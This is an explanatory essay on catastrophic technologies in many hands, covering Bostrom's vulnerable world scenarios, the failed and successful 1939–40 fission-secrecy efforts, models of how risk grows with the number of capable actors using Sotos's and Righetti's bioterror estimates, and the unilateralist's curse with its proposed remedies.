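# Will Everyone Refrain? Dangerous Capabilities in Many Hands and the Case For and Against a Universal Restriction

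## What it means for everyone to refrain

Some technologies let one person, company or state seriously harm everybody else. While only a few parties hold such a technology, the rest of the world can watch them, bargain with them or threaten them. Once many independent parties hold it, if goodwill is the only safeguard, safety depends on every one of them holding back. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have asked how far anyone can rely on such restraint, and whether a single rule binding everybody is the remedy where it is unreliable. Their examples include nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

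The parties that matter are the capable actors, meaning any person, group, firm, state or AI system that could carry out the dangerous act from start to finish. Somebody who has a recipe for a weapon but cannot get the ingredients is not a capable actor.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In Bostrom's history, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough if arranged in the right way. The physicist Leo Szilard, who in reality conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, discovers this and sees that he must keep it secret.

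A physicist who wants to keep a dangerous discovery secret can ask his colleagues to stop publishing. If he gives no reason, few will listen, and if he explains, he has spread the secret himself. Meanwhile, physics advances until any inventive science student could make the same discovery. Secrecy therefore needs restraint from everyone who knows about the discovery and everyone who will later rediscover it.

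So Szilard and Albert Einstein go to President Roosevelt, who bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Even if the Supreme Court lets the ban stand, the dismissed physicists guess at the reason for it, and some guess right. One of them tells a friend to impress him. Another, who thinks the ban foolish, publishes the secret in protest. An employee at a government laboratory reveals it through carelessness, a spy passes it on deliberately, and scientists abroad, whom American law does not bind, discover it on their own.

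After a few cities have been destroyed, governments might be willing to confiscate the ingredients, but they could hardly get rid of all metal. They could ban glassmaking, but shards would remain for years, and some people would have hidden their batteries before the police came. In what he calls the optimistic version, Bostrom imagines paid informants, raids on homes and execution on the spot for possession, and still expects nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious to destroy many cities.

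Bostrom stipulates the convenient physics in his story and leaves open whether any future technology will resemble it. In the actual world, the difficulty of making fissile material prevented much of the spread of nuclear weapons that goodwill could not have prevented. Nine states have nuclear weapons and, so far as anyone knows, no private group ever has. Even so, nine states can contain many more than nine actors capable of using them. Bostrom cites evidence that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch American weapons extended several levels down the chain of command, and that more officers were physically able to launch them than were authorized to.

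Szilard tried the first step. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart pieced the episode together from private papers and interviews. In the spring of 1939, Szilard and a few fellow refugees asked physicists outside the dictatorships to submit their papers on uranium fission to journals as usual but delay printing. Enrico Fermi disliked the idea but went along with it for a time. Leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington promised support, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such a pact, and they expected to lose credit and funding to whoever broke it first. A mistaken news report had also convinced them that Americans had already announced the key result. They published in April, and physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments.

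Joliot's team had no ill will and were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was, but they thought a bomb was a long way off and doubted that the others would refrain.

A second attempt went better. In 1940 American physicists held back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got the figure wrong, gave up on carbon and spent the war short of the rare alternative. But in June two Berkeley physicists published an important result, the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Other scientists protested, which helped to settle the argument over secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them, and within a few weeks the censorship of American fission research was total. Weart thinks the silence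 on carbon may have affected the course of the war. Partial restraint was useful because the bomb was hard to build and a delay of a year or two mattered. It would have helped very little if a bomb could have been made with glass and batteries.

### Conduct and consent

"Everyone has to agree" can mean two things, which debates about dangerous technology often confuse. Unanimity of conduct means that every capable actor refrains from the act, for whatever reason, such as conscience, fear or lack of interest. Unanimity of consent means that every party whose agreement is needed accepts a common rule. Either can exist without the other. Every government might sign a treaty that one laboratory worker then breaks. A criminal law binds people who never accepted it, and many of them obey.

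Enforcement can take the place of willing restraint. If the police can reliably stop a forbidden act before it happens, which Bostrom calls preventive policing, it no longer matters that a few people want to commit it. Punishment afterwards is a weaker substitute because it does not deter the few people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual.

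But someone has to enforce the restriction in every territory where a capable actor might live, which requires the second kind of unanimity, among states. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett points out that a state can tax, conscript and jail its citizens. No world government can do the same to states, so each state decides for itself whether to join an agreement. Clever drafting helps only a little. For example, regulations adopted by the World Health Organization's assembly bind every member that does not expressly reject them, which makes acceptance the default, but members can still opt out.

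*The Consent Problem in International Law* explains that because any state can object to a proposed rule, only changes that benefit every affected state can pass. This blocks reforms that would help most states as well as those that would do harm. A party that refuses to join is a holdout, and it need not have bad motives. Bostrom gives the example of a state that declines to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, that state exposes everyone else to the danger, however well governed it is otherwise. Negotiation also takes time, and by the time one reluctant state agrees, another may have changed its mind.

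Enforcement everywhere usually depends on consent, but Bostrom observes that a sufficiently dominant superpower could in theory meet the need by imposing a scheme on the rest of the world, whatever else one thought of it. There is some evidence that governments work around consent in less dramatic ways. *The Decay of Consent* (2014) examined antitrust, climate change and terrorism financing, and found that international law remains largely consensual while states increasingly turn to informal and unilateral measures, often with a marked hierarchy among them. Forcing a ban on another great power, over something it considers vital to its security, would be much harder than any of these measures.

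### How many violations are too many

Whether everyone must refrain depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose there are *n* capable actors, and disaster follows once *T* of them have performed the act. To prevent disaster, at least *n* − *T* + 1 of them must refrain, which means all of them only when *T* is 1.

A single-use harm, where *T* is 1, occurs in full once one actor performs the act. Bostrom's example is a disease that five semi-skilled people could produce in a year and that would kill billions if released at a single point. He thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years, since only one such group has to succeed. If the same team's year of work instead produced one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, because each use would do less harm even though the weapon was just as difficult to make.

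In the easy nukes scenario, devastation would take hundreds of bombers, though they would not have to know of one another. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The destruction of one city falls far short of that, so the world could tolerate some violations, but very few. If a billion people could build the bomb and 500 bombers were enough to cause devastation, more than 999,999 in every million people would have to refrain, which is still unanimity for practical purposes. The next section discusses the probability that so many people all refrain.

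A cumulative harm grows with the number of people who contribute to it, so a few violations are tolerable. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of 3. No single emitter matters much. Dangerous concentrations take time to build up, so governments can penalize polluters after the fact, and a few can escape punishment without doing much harm. The difficulty is that so many people are tempted. Hardly anyone wants to blow up a city, but Bostrom guesses that half the world's population might do something slightly harmful to save less than 1 per cent of their annual income.

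The classification also depends on which harm one wants to prevent. For a city's residents, one easy nuke is a single-use harm.

### The economists' types

Economists draw similar distinctions for public goods, which are goods that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. Safety from a catastrophe is such a good. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that the amount available to all may be the sum of individual contributions, the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule).

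This fits dangerous acts closely. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if an actor refrains and 0 if it acts. When a single use can cause the harm, safety equals the minimum of all the *x*ᵢ, so it falls to zero if even one actor acts. When the harm is cumulative, safety depends on their sum. For someone who wants the disaster, the rule is best-shot, since one success is enough.

In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) applied these ideas to states, calling them aggregate effort, weakest link and single best effort. Slowing climate change depends on aggregate effort, and Anomaly (2009) remarks in a review of the book that it can go ahead without Monaco. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good and needs every country. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort. Barrett also has a category, mutual restraint, for goods that states supply by *not* doing something. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016)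 reproduces his examples, including the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing.

Mutual restraint is a slightly awkward member of the set because it describes what each state contributes but not how the contributions add up. Barrett's 2006 chapter uses the ozone layer as an example of mutual restraint and also calls it a summation good, because the outcome depends on total emissions. Classifying a ban as mutual restraint therefore does not settle how many violators would make it fail. One technology can also raise several problems. Grace treats the technical work of making a superintelligence (roughly, an AI that far exceeds human abilities) safe as a single best effort, and reserves mutual restraint for the temptation of governments to seize its benefits for themselves.

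Hirshleifer's theory offers some encouragement, since it showed that people fall short less badly under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary summing rule, and worse under best-shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989) strongly confirmed the pattern. The intuition is that nobody can rely on the efforts of others when his own failure lowers the result for everyone. The eradication of smallpox suggests that states, too, can sometimes all do their part. It saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year for about $100 million beyond the ordinary cost of control, though Barrett records that even this effort nearly failed.

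This is only modest comfort where the act is deliberate destruction, because the result concerns people who want the good but are tempted to shirk, not people who want the catastrophe. Trust is also a problem. Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good and expects countries to spend too little on prevention and more on stockpiling vaccines, since none can rely on the rest to stop an attack. Joliot's team had reasoned similarly.

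Anomaly raises a different objection when Barrett extends his framework to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement: many people have no informed view of these techniques, and the predictions of danger may prove wrong. The public-goods argument works where nearly everybody can recognize the outcome as a benefit, as with preventing a doomsday pathogen. For a technology with large benefits and disputed risks, advocates of a ban must first establish the harm.

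### What counts as a universal restriction

A universal restriction is a single rule against an act or technology. It binds every capable actor, and authorities enforce it everywhere. Even a narrow rule, such as a ban on building one kind of weapon, is universal if it applies to everyone who could build it, including governments.

A national law can be enforced, but it doesn't cover everyone. Roosevelt's imaginary ban stops at the American border and exempts the government's own laboratories, where some of the leaks originate. Identical laws in every country, each properly enforced, would amount to a universal restriction, but if a single use is enough to cause the harm, one country without such a law could defeat the restriction.

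A voluntary moratorium can apply widely even if no one can enforce it. Szilard's 1939 pact easily crossed borders, but nobody could hold Joliot to it. Such an arrangement depends on everyone complying and on each participant believing that the others will keep their word.

Limits on access, by contrast, reduce the number of capable actors. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies might supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that laboratories would not buy their own machines. This requires a chokepoint, a scarce input or service that few suppliers control. Enriched uranium is one, but window glass is too widely available to serve this purpose. A universal restriction may use a chokepoint for enforcement, but limiting access does not by itself forbid anything to those who still have it. The DNA companies and their staff would remain capable actors, which is why Bostrom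 also wants background checks on people who work in certain laboratories.

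## How the risk grows with the number of capable actors

If a single use is enough for disaster, safety depends on the chance that nobody acts. Suppose there are *N* capable actors, and each has the same chance *p* of performing the act during some period, such as a year. The arithmetic is the same whether people act out of malice, by mistake or for money. One actor refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If the actors decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, or (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

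1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

| Chance that a given actor acts | 10 actors | 1,000 actors | 100,000 actors | 1 million actors | 10 million actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

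The same figures recur because the risk depends almost entirely on the product *N* × *p*, the average number of actors who will act. While the product is well below 1, the risk is roughly equal to it, so ten times as many actors means roughly ten times the risk. When the product is 1, the risk is 63 per cent. As the product rises further, the risk levels off towards 100 per cent.

To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, ten actors can each pose a risk of one in a thousand, but a million actors can each pose a risk of only one in a hundred million. No test of character could distinguish a person who poses that risk from one who poses a risk of one in a million, yet in a population of a million that difference raises the total risk from 1 per cent to 63 per cent.

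### How long a civilization lasts

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, applied this reasoning to biotechnology in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). In his model, *E* people are able to end civilization, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year. Over *y* years there are *E* × *y* chances for it to happen, so the probability that civilization survives is

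*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)ᴱʸ

The median survival time is the *y* at which this equals one half, or ln 0.5 / (*E* ln(1 − *P*)). When *P* is small, ln(1 − *P*) is very close to −*P*, so the median is about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*).

Sotos used the number of scientists who had written five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, about 179,765, as a stand-in for *E*. Nobody knows *P*. If it is one in ten million, the median is about 39 years, and if it is one in a hundred million, about 390 years. Sotos (2021) used one in a million in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* and thought even that was probably too low. With 180,000 people, that value gives a median of less than four years. If it had been right in 2015, civilization would have had about a 14 per cent chance of lasting until 2026, so its survival is some evidence against that value.

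If the risk stays constant, a civilization that survives the median time of 39 years has even odds of surviving another 39. One in 1,024 civilizations would survive ten such periods.

Cooper had already proposed the same mechanism in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). The paradox is that nothing suggests Earth is special, but there is hardly any sign of intelligent life elsewhere. Cooper's answer is that every community able to build spacecraft also works out its own genetic chemistry almost immediately, and destroys itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everybody. In Sotos's model, every civilization ends in the long run if *E* and *P* are constant and above zero, because the chance of surviving *y* years, (1 − *P*)ᴱʸ, approaches zero. The time this takes depends on *E* and *P*. For all but one in a thousand civilizations to end within ten years, 179,765 capable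 actors would each need a yearly probability of about one in 260,000 of causing the collapse.

Sotos's 2021 essay also calculates how much one extra capable actor shortens the median time until someone ends civilization. If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the median is 231 years, and adding one more biologist shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and one more shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of biologists, and Sotos concludes that a superintelligence might add little to the danger in a world where many people can already end civilization. That conclusion depends heavily on measuring danger by the median time. Each newcomer adds nearly the same one in a million to the yearly risk, and removes less time only because the median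 is already shorter. Sotos also imagines a far more murderous superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilization each year, which he counts as equal to 50,000 biologists. If only 3,000 biologists were already capable, it would cut the median from 231 years to about 13.

### Who counts as capable

Sotos assumes that people with sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques could make, or at least copy, a plague that would end civilization, but admits that such knowledge has no clear definition. Publishing five papers on the subject does not mean that someone could do this. Many of the 179,765 people counted presumably worked on crops or cancer and never handled a dangerous virus. But the count also misses people who learned their skills in companies or government laboratories and published little.

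Money may be the tighter limit. Sotos estimates that 2,755 people and families could have paid for the job in 2021 if it cost a billion dollars, but only 228 if it cost ten billion. With 2,755 capable actors at one in a million each, the median rises to 251 years. The choice of proxy therefore changes the median about 65-fold, even with *P* unchanged.

A newer estimate, Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), separates ability from intent and success. It considers only individuals and very small groups who might release a virus. It starts with people worldwide who could afford the equipment: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. Righetti guessed that about 20 per cent of the first group, 1 per cent of the second and 0.1 per cent of the third could synthesize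 a known virus in a laboratory. After allowing for practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding detection, the model gives about 89,000 capable people, with a 90 per cent range from 23,000 to 405,000.

That is half of Sotos's figure, and it is for copying a known virus, a much easier task than ending civilization. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought an individual was unlikely to discover a new pandemic pathogen alone.

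Very few of the 89,000 would try. Righetti puts the rate at 0.3 attempts a year per million people for the biologists and a tenth of that or less for everyone else. A virus, if released, would have about a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. The estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 per cent, with a range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. The median estimate of six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work was 0.1 per cent.

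Dividing 0.15 per cent by 89,000 people gives each person a yearly probability of roughly one in 60 million of causing an epidemic that kills 10,000 people or more. This lies between Sotos's one in ten million and one in a hundred million, but Sotos's *P* is the probability of ending civilization. *P* also counts only successful attempts, so basing it on a guess about how many people would *try* overstates the danger. If Righetti is even roughly right about lone attackers, the *P* for ending civilization should be a good deal lower than one in 60 million, though states and large organizations, which Righetti leaves out, could raise it.

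### Unequal and uncertain probabilities

Real people differ in how likely they are to act. Sotos remarks in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that variation in *P* lowers the chance of survival, which is true for one kind of variation but not for another.

Fixed differences between actors lower the chance that everyone refrains, because a product of numbers with a given average is largest when the numbers are all equal. If two actors each have a 0.1 probability of not refraining, the chance that both refrain is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If one has a probability of 0 and the other 0.2, the average is still 0.1, but the chance that both refrain falls to 1 × 0.8 = 0.80.

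Now suppose the two actors share the same probability *P*, but nobody knows whether it is 0 or 0.2, and the two values are equally likely. The chance of survival is then either 1 or 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which averages to 0.82. If *P* were known to be 0.1, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so uncertainty about a shared *P* slightly raises expected survival.

With the tiny probabilities that matter here, fixed differences between actors barely change the risk as long as the average stays the same. Sotos's later essay shows that an actor with three times the usual probability counts as three actors, so only the total matters. This rule works well for probabilities up to about 0.1. A single very dangerous person can still raise the total a great deal. If one of the 2,755 billionaire families had a 15 per cent chance each year, the median would drop from 251 years to 4.2.

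The same weighting applies when a technology spreads to less committed people. Righetti considers future AI systems that coach amateurs through the laboratory work and help them plan an attack. In that scenario, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05 per cent, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti expects to attempt an attack less often.

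Uncertainty about a shared *P*, by contrast, has a large effect. Suppose that, for Sotos's 179,765 people over 39 years, *P* is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a hundred million. In the first case civilization almost certainly ends, and in the second it has a 93 per cent chance of surviving, so expected survival is 47 per cent. Putting the average of the two values into the formula would instead give 3 per cent. A single best guess for *P* can therefore make survival look much less likely than the evidence warrants.

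### Imitation, growth and failed attempts

Actors also influence one another. If 1,000 people each have one chance in 10,000 of acting and decide independently, the risk that at least one acts is 9.5 per cent. If they all belong to one movement and always act together or not at all, the risk is only 0.01 per cent. If no two of them ever act in the same period, it is 10 per cent, and no pattern of influence can raise it above *N* × *p*. So when *N* × *p* is small, independence is close to the worst case for a single-use harm.

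Clustering raises the risk of harms that take several acts. Suppose a disaster requires ten of those 1,000 people to attack in the same period. Independent actors would practically never do so, but the movement would with a probability of one in 10,000.

These comparisons hold each person's *p* fixed, but imitation can raise it. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, half of them by people with no connection to a group. Bostrom expects that everyone in his easy nukes story would be aware of the option after the first nuclear attack. But publicity does not always have this effect. The Covid-19 pandemic apparently did not lead ISIS or al-Qaeda to think more about biological weapons.

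A constant *E* is as unrealistic as a constant *P*. If the number of capable people started at 179,765 and grew by 5 per cent a year, the median at one in ten million would fall from 39 years to about 22. At one in a hundred million, it would fall further, from 390 years to about 60, because the number of people would have longer to grow.

The formula also leaves out learning from failure. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that an AI system is safe, considers a system with many parts, any one of which might cause a catastrophe by itself. It calls 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ a naive model because developers may notice failed attempts and react. It replaces the formula with two quantities, the chance of at least one competent attempt and the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone catches one.

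Learning from failed attempts can greatly reduce the risk. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and nobody learns anything, 20 attempts produce a catastrophe with a probability of 88 per cent. If the first failure always comes to light and leads the developer to shut off every later attempt, the risk is 10 per cent however many attempts would have followed.

A developer can switch off its own system, but closing off a dangerous capability to everyone would mean adopting a universal restriction late, and failures do not reliably lead to one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to make biological agents such as anthrax, failed, and turned to sarin gas instead, yet people kept their access to biology. Would-be attackers can also learn from failures.

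### Halving the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom argues that where access is hard to limit and a technology makes mass destruction easy for individuals, reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction would help surprisingly little. He suggests that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

He gives the reason in words, but the figures are easy to derive. Let *R* be the number of people in the residual who have the weapon, and let *T*, as before, be the number of uses that causes devastation. Devastation follows if *R* is at least *T*. Nobody can know *T* for a technology that hasn't been invented. Bostrom proposes treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If an average person could kill a million people with some new device, the toll might just as well be ten million, a hundred million, a billion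 or everyone.

Suppose then that *T* lies somewhere between 1 and 10ᵐ, with equal probability for each factor of ten. As long as *R* is in that range, the chance that *T* is no larger than *R* is log₁₀ *R* / *m*. Halving *R* lowers that chance by log₁₀ 2 / *m*, or about 0.30 / *m*. That is 10 percentage points if the range spans three orders of magnitude, and 5 if it spans six. Halving *R* prevents devastation only if *T* falls between *R*/2 and *R*, which is a small part of the range on a logarithmic scale.

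The result depends on the prior, the probabilities one assigns to *T* beforehand. When the residual shrinks from 1,000 people to 500, the effect is as follows.

| Assumption about *T* | Risk with 1,000 people | Risk with 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 1 million, each factor of ten equally likely | 50% | 45% |
| 1 to 1,000, each factor of ten equally likely | 100% | 90% |
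| 100 to 1,000, equally likely on the same logarithmic scale | 100% | 70% |
| 1 to 1,000, each whole number equally likely | 100% | 50% |

The last assumption makes halving look very effective, but it puts 90 per cent of the probability on values of *T* above 100. This means that devastation would nearly always take hundreds of attackers, and there is no obvious reason to believe that. Bostrom's prior is more sensible for somebody who doesn't know the scale of the weapon at all.

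His estimate may even be too generous. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. If each had a weapon that could kill a million people, halving their number would still leave 4,000 people who could together kill four billion. He counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, so halving the residual would not prevent devastation.

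The conclusion reverses when there are few capable actors. If only a few hundred specialists can use the technology, and there is a 1 per cent chance that even one of them belongs to the residual, halving the proportion of such people halves the risk. Bostrom accepts this for the first years after a discovery, when using it may still take expertise and a particular kind of laboratory. Closer screening of job applicants could make a real difference during that time.

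### What lowers the risk

If each of Sotos's 179,765 people has a yearly probability *P* of one in ten million, the risk over a century is 83 per cent. Halving either the number of capable actors or *P* lowers it to 59 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would require cutting one of them about 180-fold, to some 1,000 capable actors or to a yearly probability of one in 1.8 billion each.

The two cuts are equivalent in the formula but not in practice. A government can restrict access to a scarce material without knowing who is dangerous. Lowering *P* requires changing people's motives or detecting and stopping the few who act on them. Sotos considers both cuts urgent and thinks lowering *P* is probably harder.

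Reducing the harm from each act raises *T*, which can greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose that on average ten people will attack, independently of one another. Disaster is practically certain if one attack is enough to cause it, but the probability falls to about 0.3 per cent if it takes twenty. The benefit would be smaller if attackers imitated one another, since attacks would then cluster. Sotos also doubts that defence against engineered microbes can keep up, because the microbes can spread before anyone has a countermeasure, and because defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack while an attacker needs only one.

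The remaining way to reduce the risk is to shorten the period of exposure. At Sotos's figures, the risk of disaster is 16 per cent over ten years and 83 per cent over a hundred. In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable or the capability is lost, and if neither happens it is permanent. If the annual risk stays constant forever, disaster will eventually happen, however small that risk is. But if the risk started at Sotos's 1.8 per cent a year and fell by 2 per cent of its value each year, civilization would have about a 41 per cent chance of never suffering the disaster. If it fell by 10 per cent each year, the chance would be about 84 per cent.

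## When well-meaning actors disagree: the unilateralist's curse

Suppose twenty countries can each cool the Earth by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere, and all twenty want what is best for the world. Nineteen study the question and decide that spraying would do more harm than good. One decides the opposite and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for everybody.

The example comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The unilateralist's curse arises when each of several well-meaning actors can act alone. A harmful act then happens too often, because the most optimistic actor decides whether it happens. The formulas in the previous section took the probability that an actor performs the dangerous act as given. The curse explains how that probability can be substantial even among people with no bad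 motive.

### The model

Let *V* be the true value of the act for everyone, positive if the act is good on balance and negative if it is bad. Nobody knows *V*. Each of *N* actors forms an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of the other actors' errors. Each actor goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero.

When *V* is negative, an actor goes ahead by mistake if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, the chance of this is

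*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the chance that at least one of the *N* actors makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, as in the previous section.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. If *V* is −1, an actor goes ahead only when its error exceeds 1, which has a probability of about 0.159, so each actor judges correctly about 84 per cent of the time. But with four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 49.9 per cent, and with five it is 57.8 per cent.

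| True value of the act | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 13% |

In this model, well-meaning actors seldom make very large mistakes, so most of the harm from the curse comes from moderately bad acts. The model measures harm relative to the size of a typical error, not in lives or money, so a moderately bad act can still be a catastrophe. When the consequences of a new technology are very hard to foresee, the typical error may be as large as the harm from a disaster, which would then count as only −1.

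If *V* is +1, all five actors wrongly hold back in about one case in 10,000, so a good act almost always goes ahead. The group is therefore strongly biased towards action, although no individual member is. If people also overrate their own ideas, the group's bias is stronger still.

### The winner's curse and the jury theorem

Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field, and each estimates how much oil the field holds. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to win, and it has probably overestimated. The effect worsens as the number of bidders grows. Bidders want a profit for themselves, whereas the actors in the unilateralist's curse want to benefit everyone, but in both cases the highest estimate determines the outcome.

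The same mathematics underlies Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If five such actors each have a 15.9 per cent chance of misjudging an act, a majority of them will be wrong only 3.1 per cent of the time. Letting any one of them act alone raises the error rate to 57.8 per cent, even though the people and their information are the same.

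### What the remedies demand

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by an amount that would remove the group's bias if everyone did the same.

The most obvious way for actors to follow the principle is to talk to each other. If they share their evidence, they may come to agree, and even if they only average their estimates, many of the errors cancel out. But talking takes time, and the actors have to know who the others are. Discussing a secret can also spread it, as in the easy nukes story. And well-informed people often still disagree after talking at length.

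An actor who cannot consult anyone can set a higher threshold, much as careful bidders lower their bids because winning would suggest that others valued the item less. An actor's decision to go ahead makes a difference only if all the others hold back, in which case their estimates were probably low. The actor should therefore estimate the act's value assuming that everyone else has judged it not worth doing. If possible acts vary in value around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are as before, two actors do best by going ahead only when their estimates exceed 0.54. For four actors the threshold is about 1, and for five the same method gives about 1.13. To calculate the threshold, actors need a fair idea of how many others there are and how reliable everyone is, and they have to assume that the others are using the same rule.

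Actors can defer by letting someone else decide, without changing their own beliefs. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest of five capable actors may decide, there is one chance of a mistake instead of five, even though that person is no wiser than the rest. More plausible rules are to obey existing laws and institutions or to hold a majority vote. An actor who cannot organize a vote can imagine one and go ahead only if the majority would probably approve.

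The effect of these rules on five actors, if all of them comply, is as follows.

| Rule | Harmful act (*V* = −1) goes ahead | Good act (*V* = +1) does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| Each acts only above 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The higher threshold works without any communication, but the actors pay for it by missing one good act in twenty.

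### When one actor ignores the remedy

Bostrom and colleagues define a policy as lifting the curse if it would be expected to remove the bias when everyone follows it. Some actors may not follow it. If four of the five use the higher threshold and one continues to trust its own estimate, the chance of the harmful act rises from 8 to 21 per cent. If four abide by a majority vote and one goes ahead whenever it privately approves, the chance rises from 3 to 17 per cent.

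In a larger group, most of the danger can remain even when compliance is high. Suppose that 95 of 100 capable actors never act alone, and the other five follow their own estimates. The chance of a harmful act with a value of −1 is then 57.8 per cent, the same as if the 95 did not exist. The remedy was meant to remove the need for all actors to behave the same way, but it depends on all of them complying with it.

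The paper describes a case like this, in which five nations can each carry out a geoengineering project and four agree to be bound by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair, because it would influence the others without accepting the same sacrifice, and excluding it might encourage it to comply. But it could still carry out the project even if excluded.

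National laws have a similar limit. The country with the most favourable view of the act will permit it, so the curse now operates among governments.

A vote among only the actors capable of an act could exclude almost everyone it affects, and those people may think the act terrible. Some of them lack the means to perform it because they decided years ago that it was a bad idea and never developed them. The vote may therefore favour those who liked the idea from the start.

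Argument may persuade people who mean well, but not someone who wants the catastrophe. But if even one optimist remains unpersuaded, enforcement is the only remaining option.

### When one refusal is enough

In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Only one giantess refuses, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Here a single actor can prevent something good, and the mathematics is the same as when a single actor can cause harm, with the sign reversed. If a proposal has a true value of +1 and any of five parties can block it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is 57.8 per cent. With twenty parties, it is 97 per cent.

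Rules that require unanimous consent have this problem. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks. National interest surely explains many vetoes, but in the model, honest disagreement alone would produce a good number. Treaties that every signatory must ratify have the same weakness.

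The same remedies apply here. A government about to block a proposal alone should take into account that all the others thought it worthwhile, and refuse only if its own estimate of the proposal's value is very low.

Many decisions fall between these extremes. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigns to protect AI systems that might have morally important experiences, describes a hypothetical case in which ten organizations each judge a difficult question correctly 90 per cent of the time. If any of them can launch a harmful campaign alone, the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. The essay also considers a campaign that takes two organizations to launch, and at the same error rate the chance falls to 26 per cent. Requiring more partners makes harmful acts less likely but also makes good ones easier to block.

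A majority rule does so well in the table above because it avoids both extremes. But it works only if someone can make the minority comply, which is hard among states.

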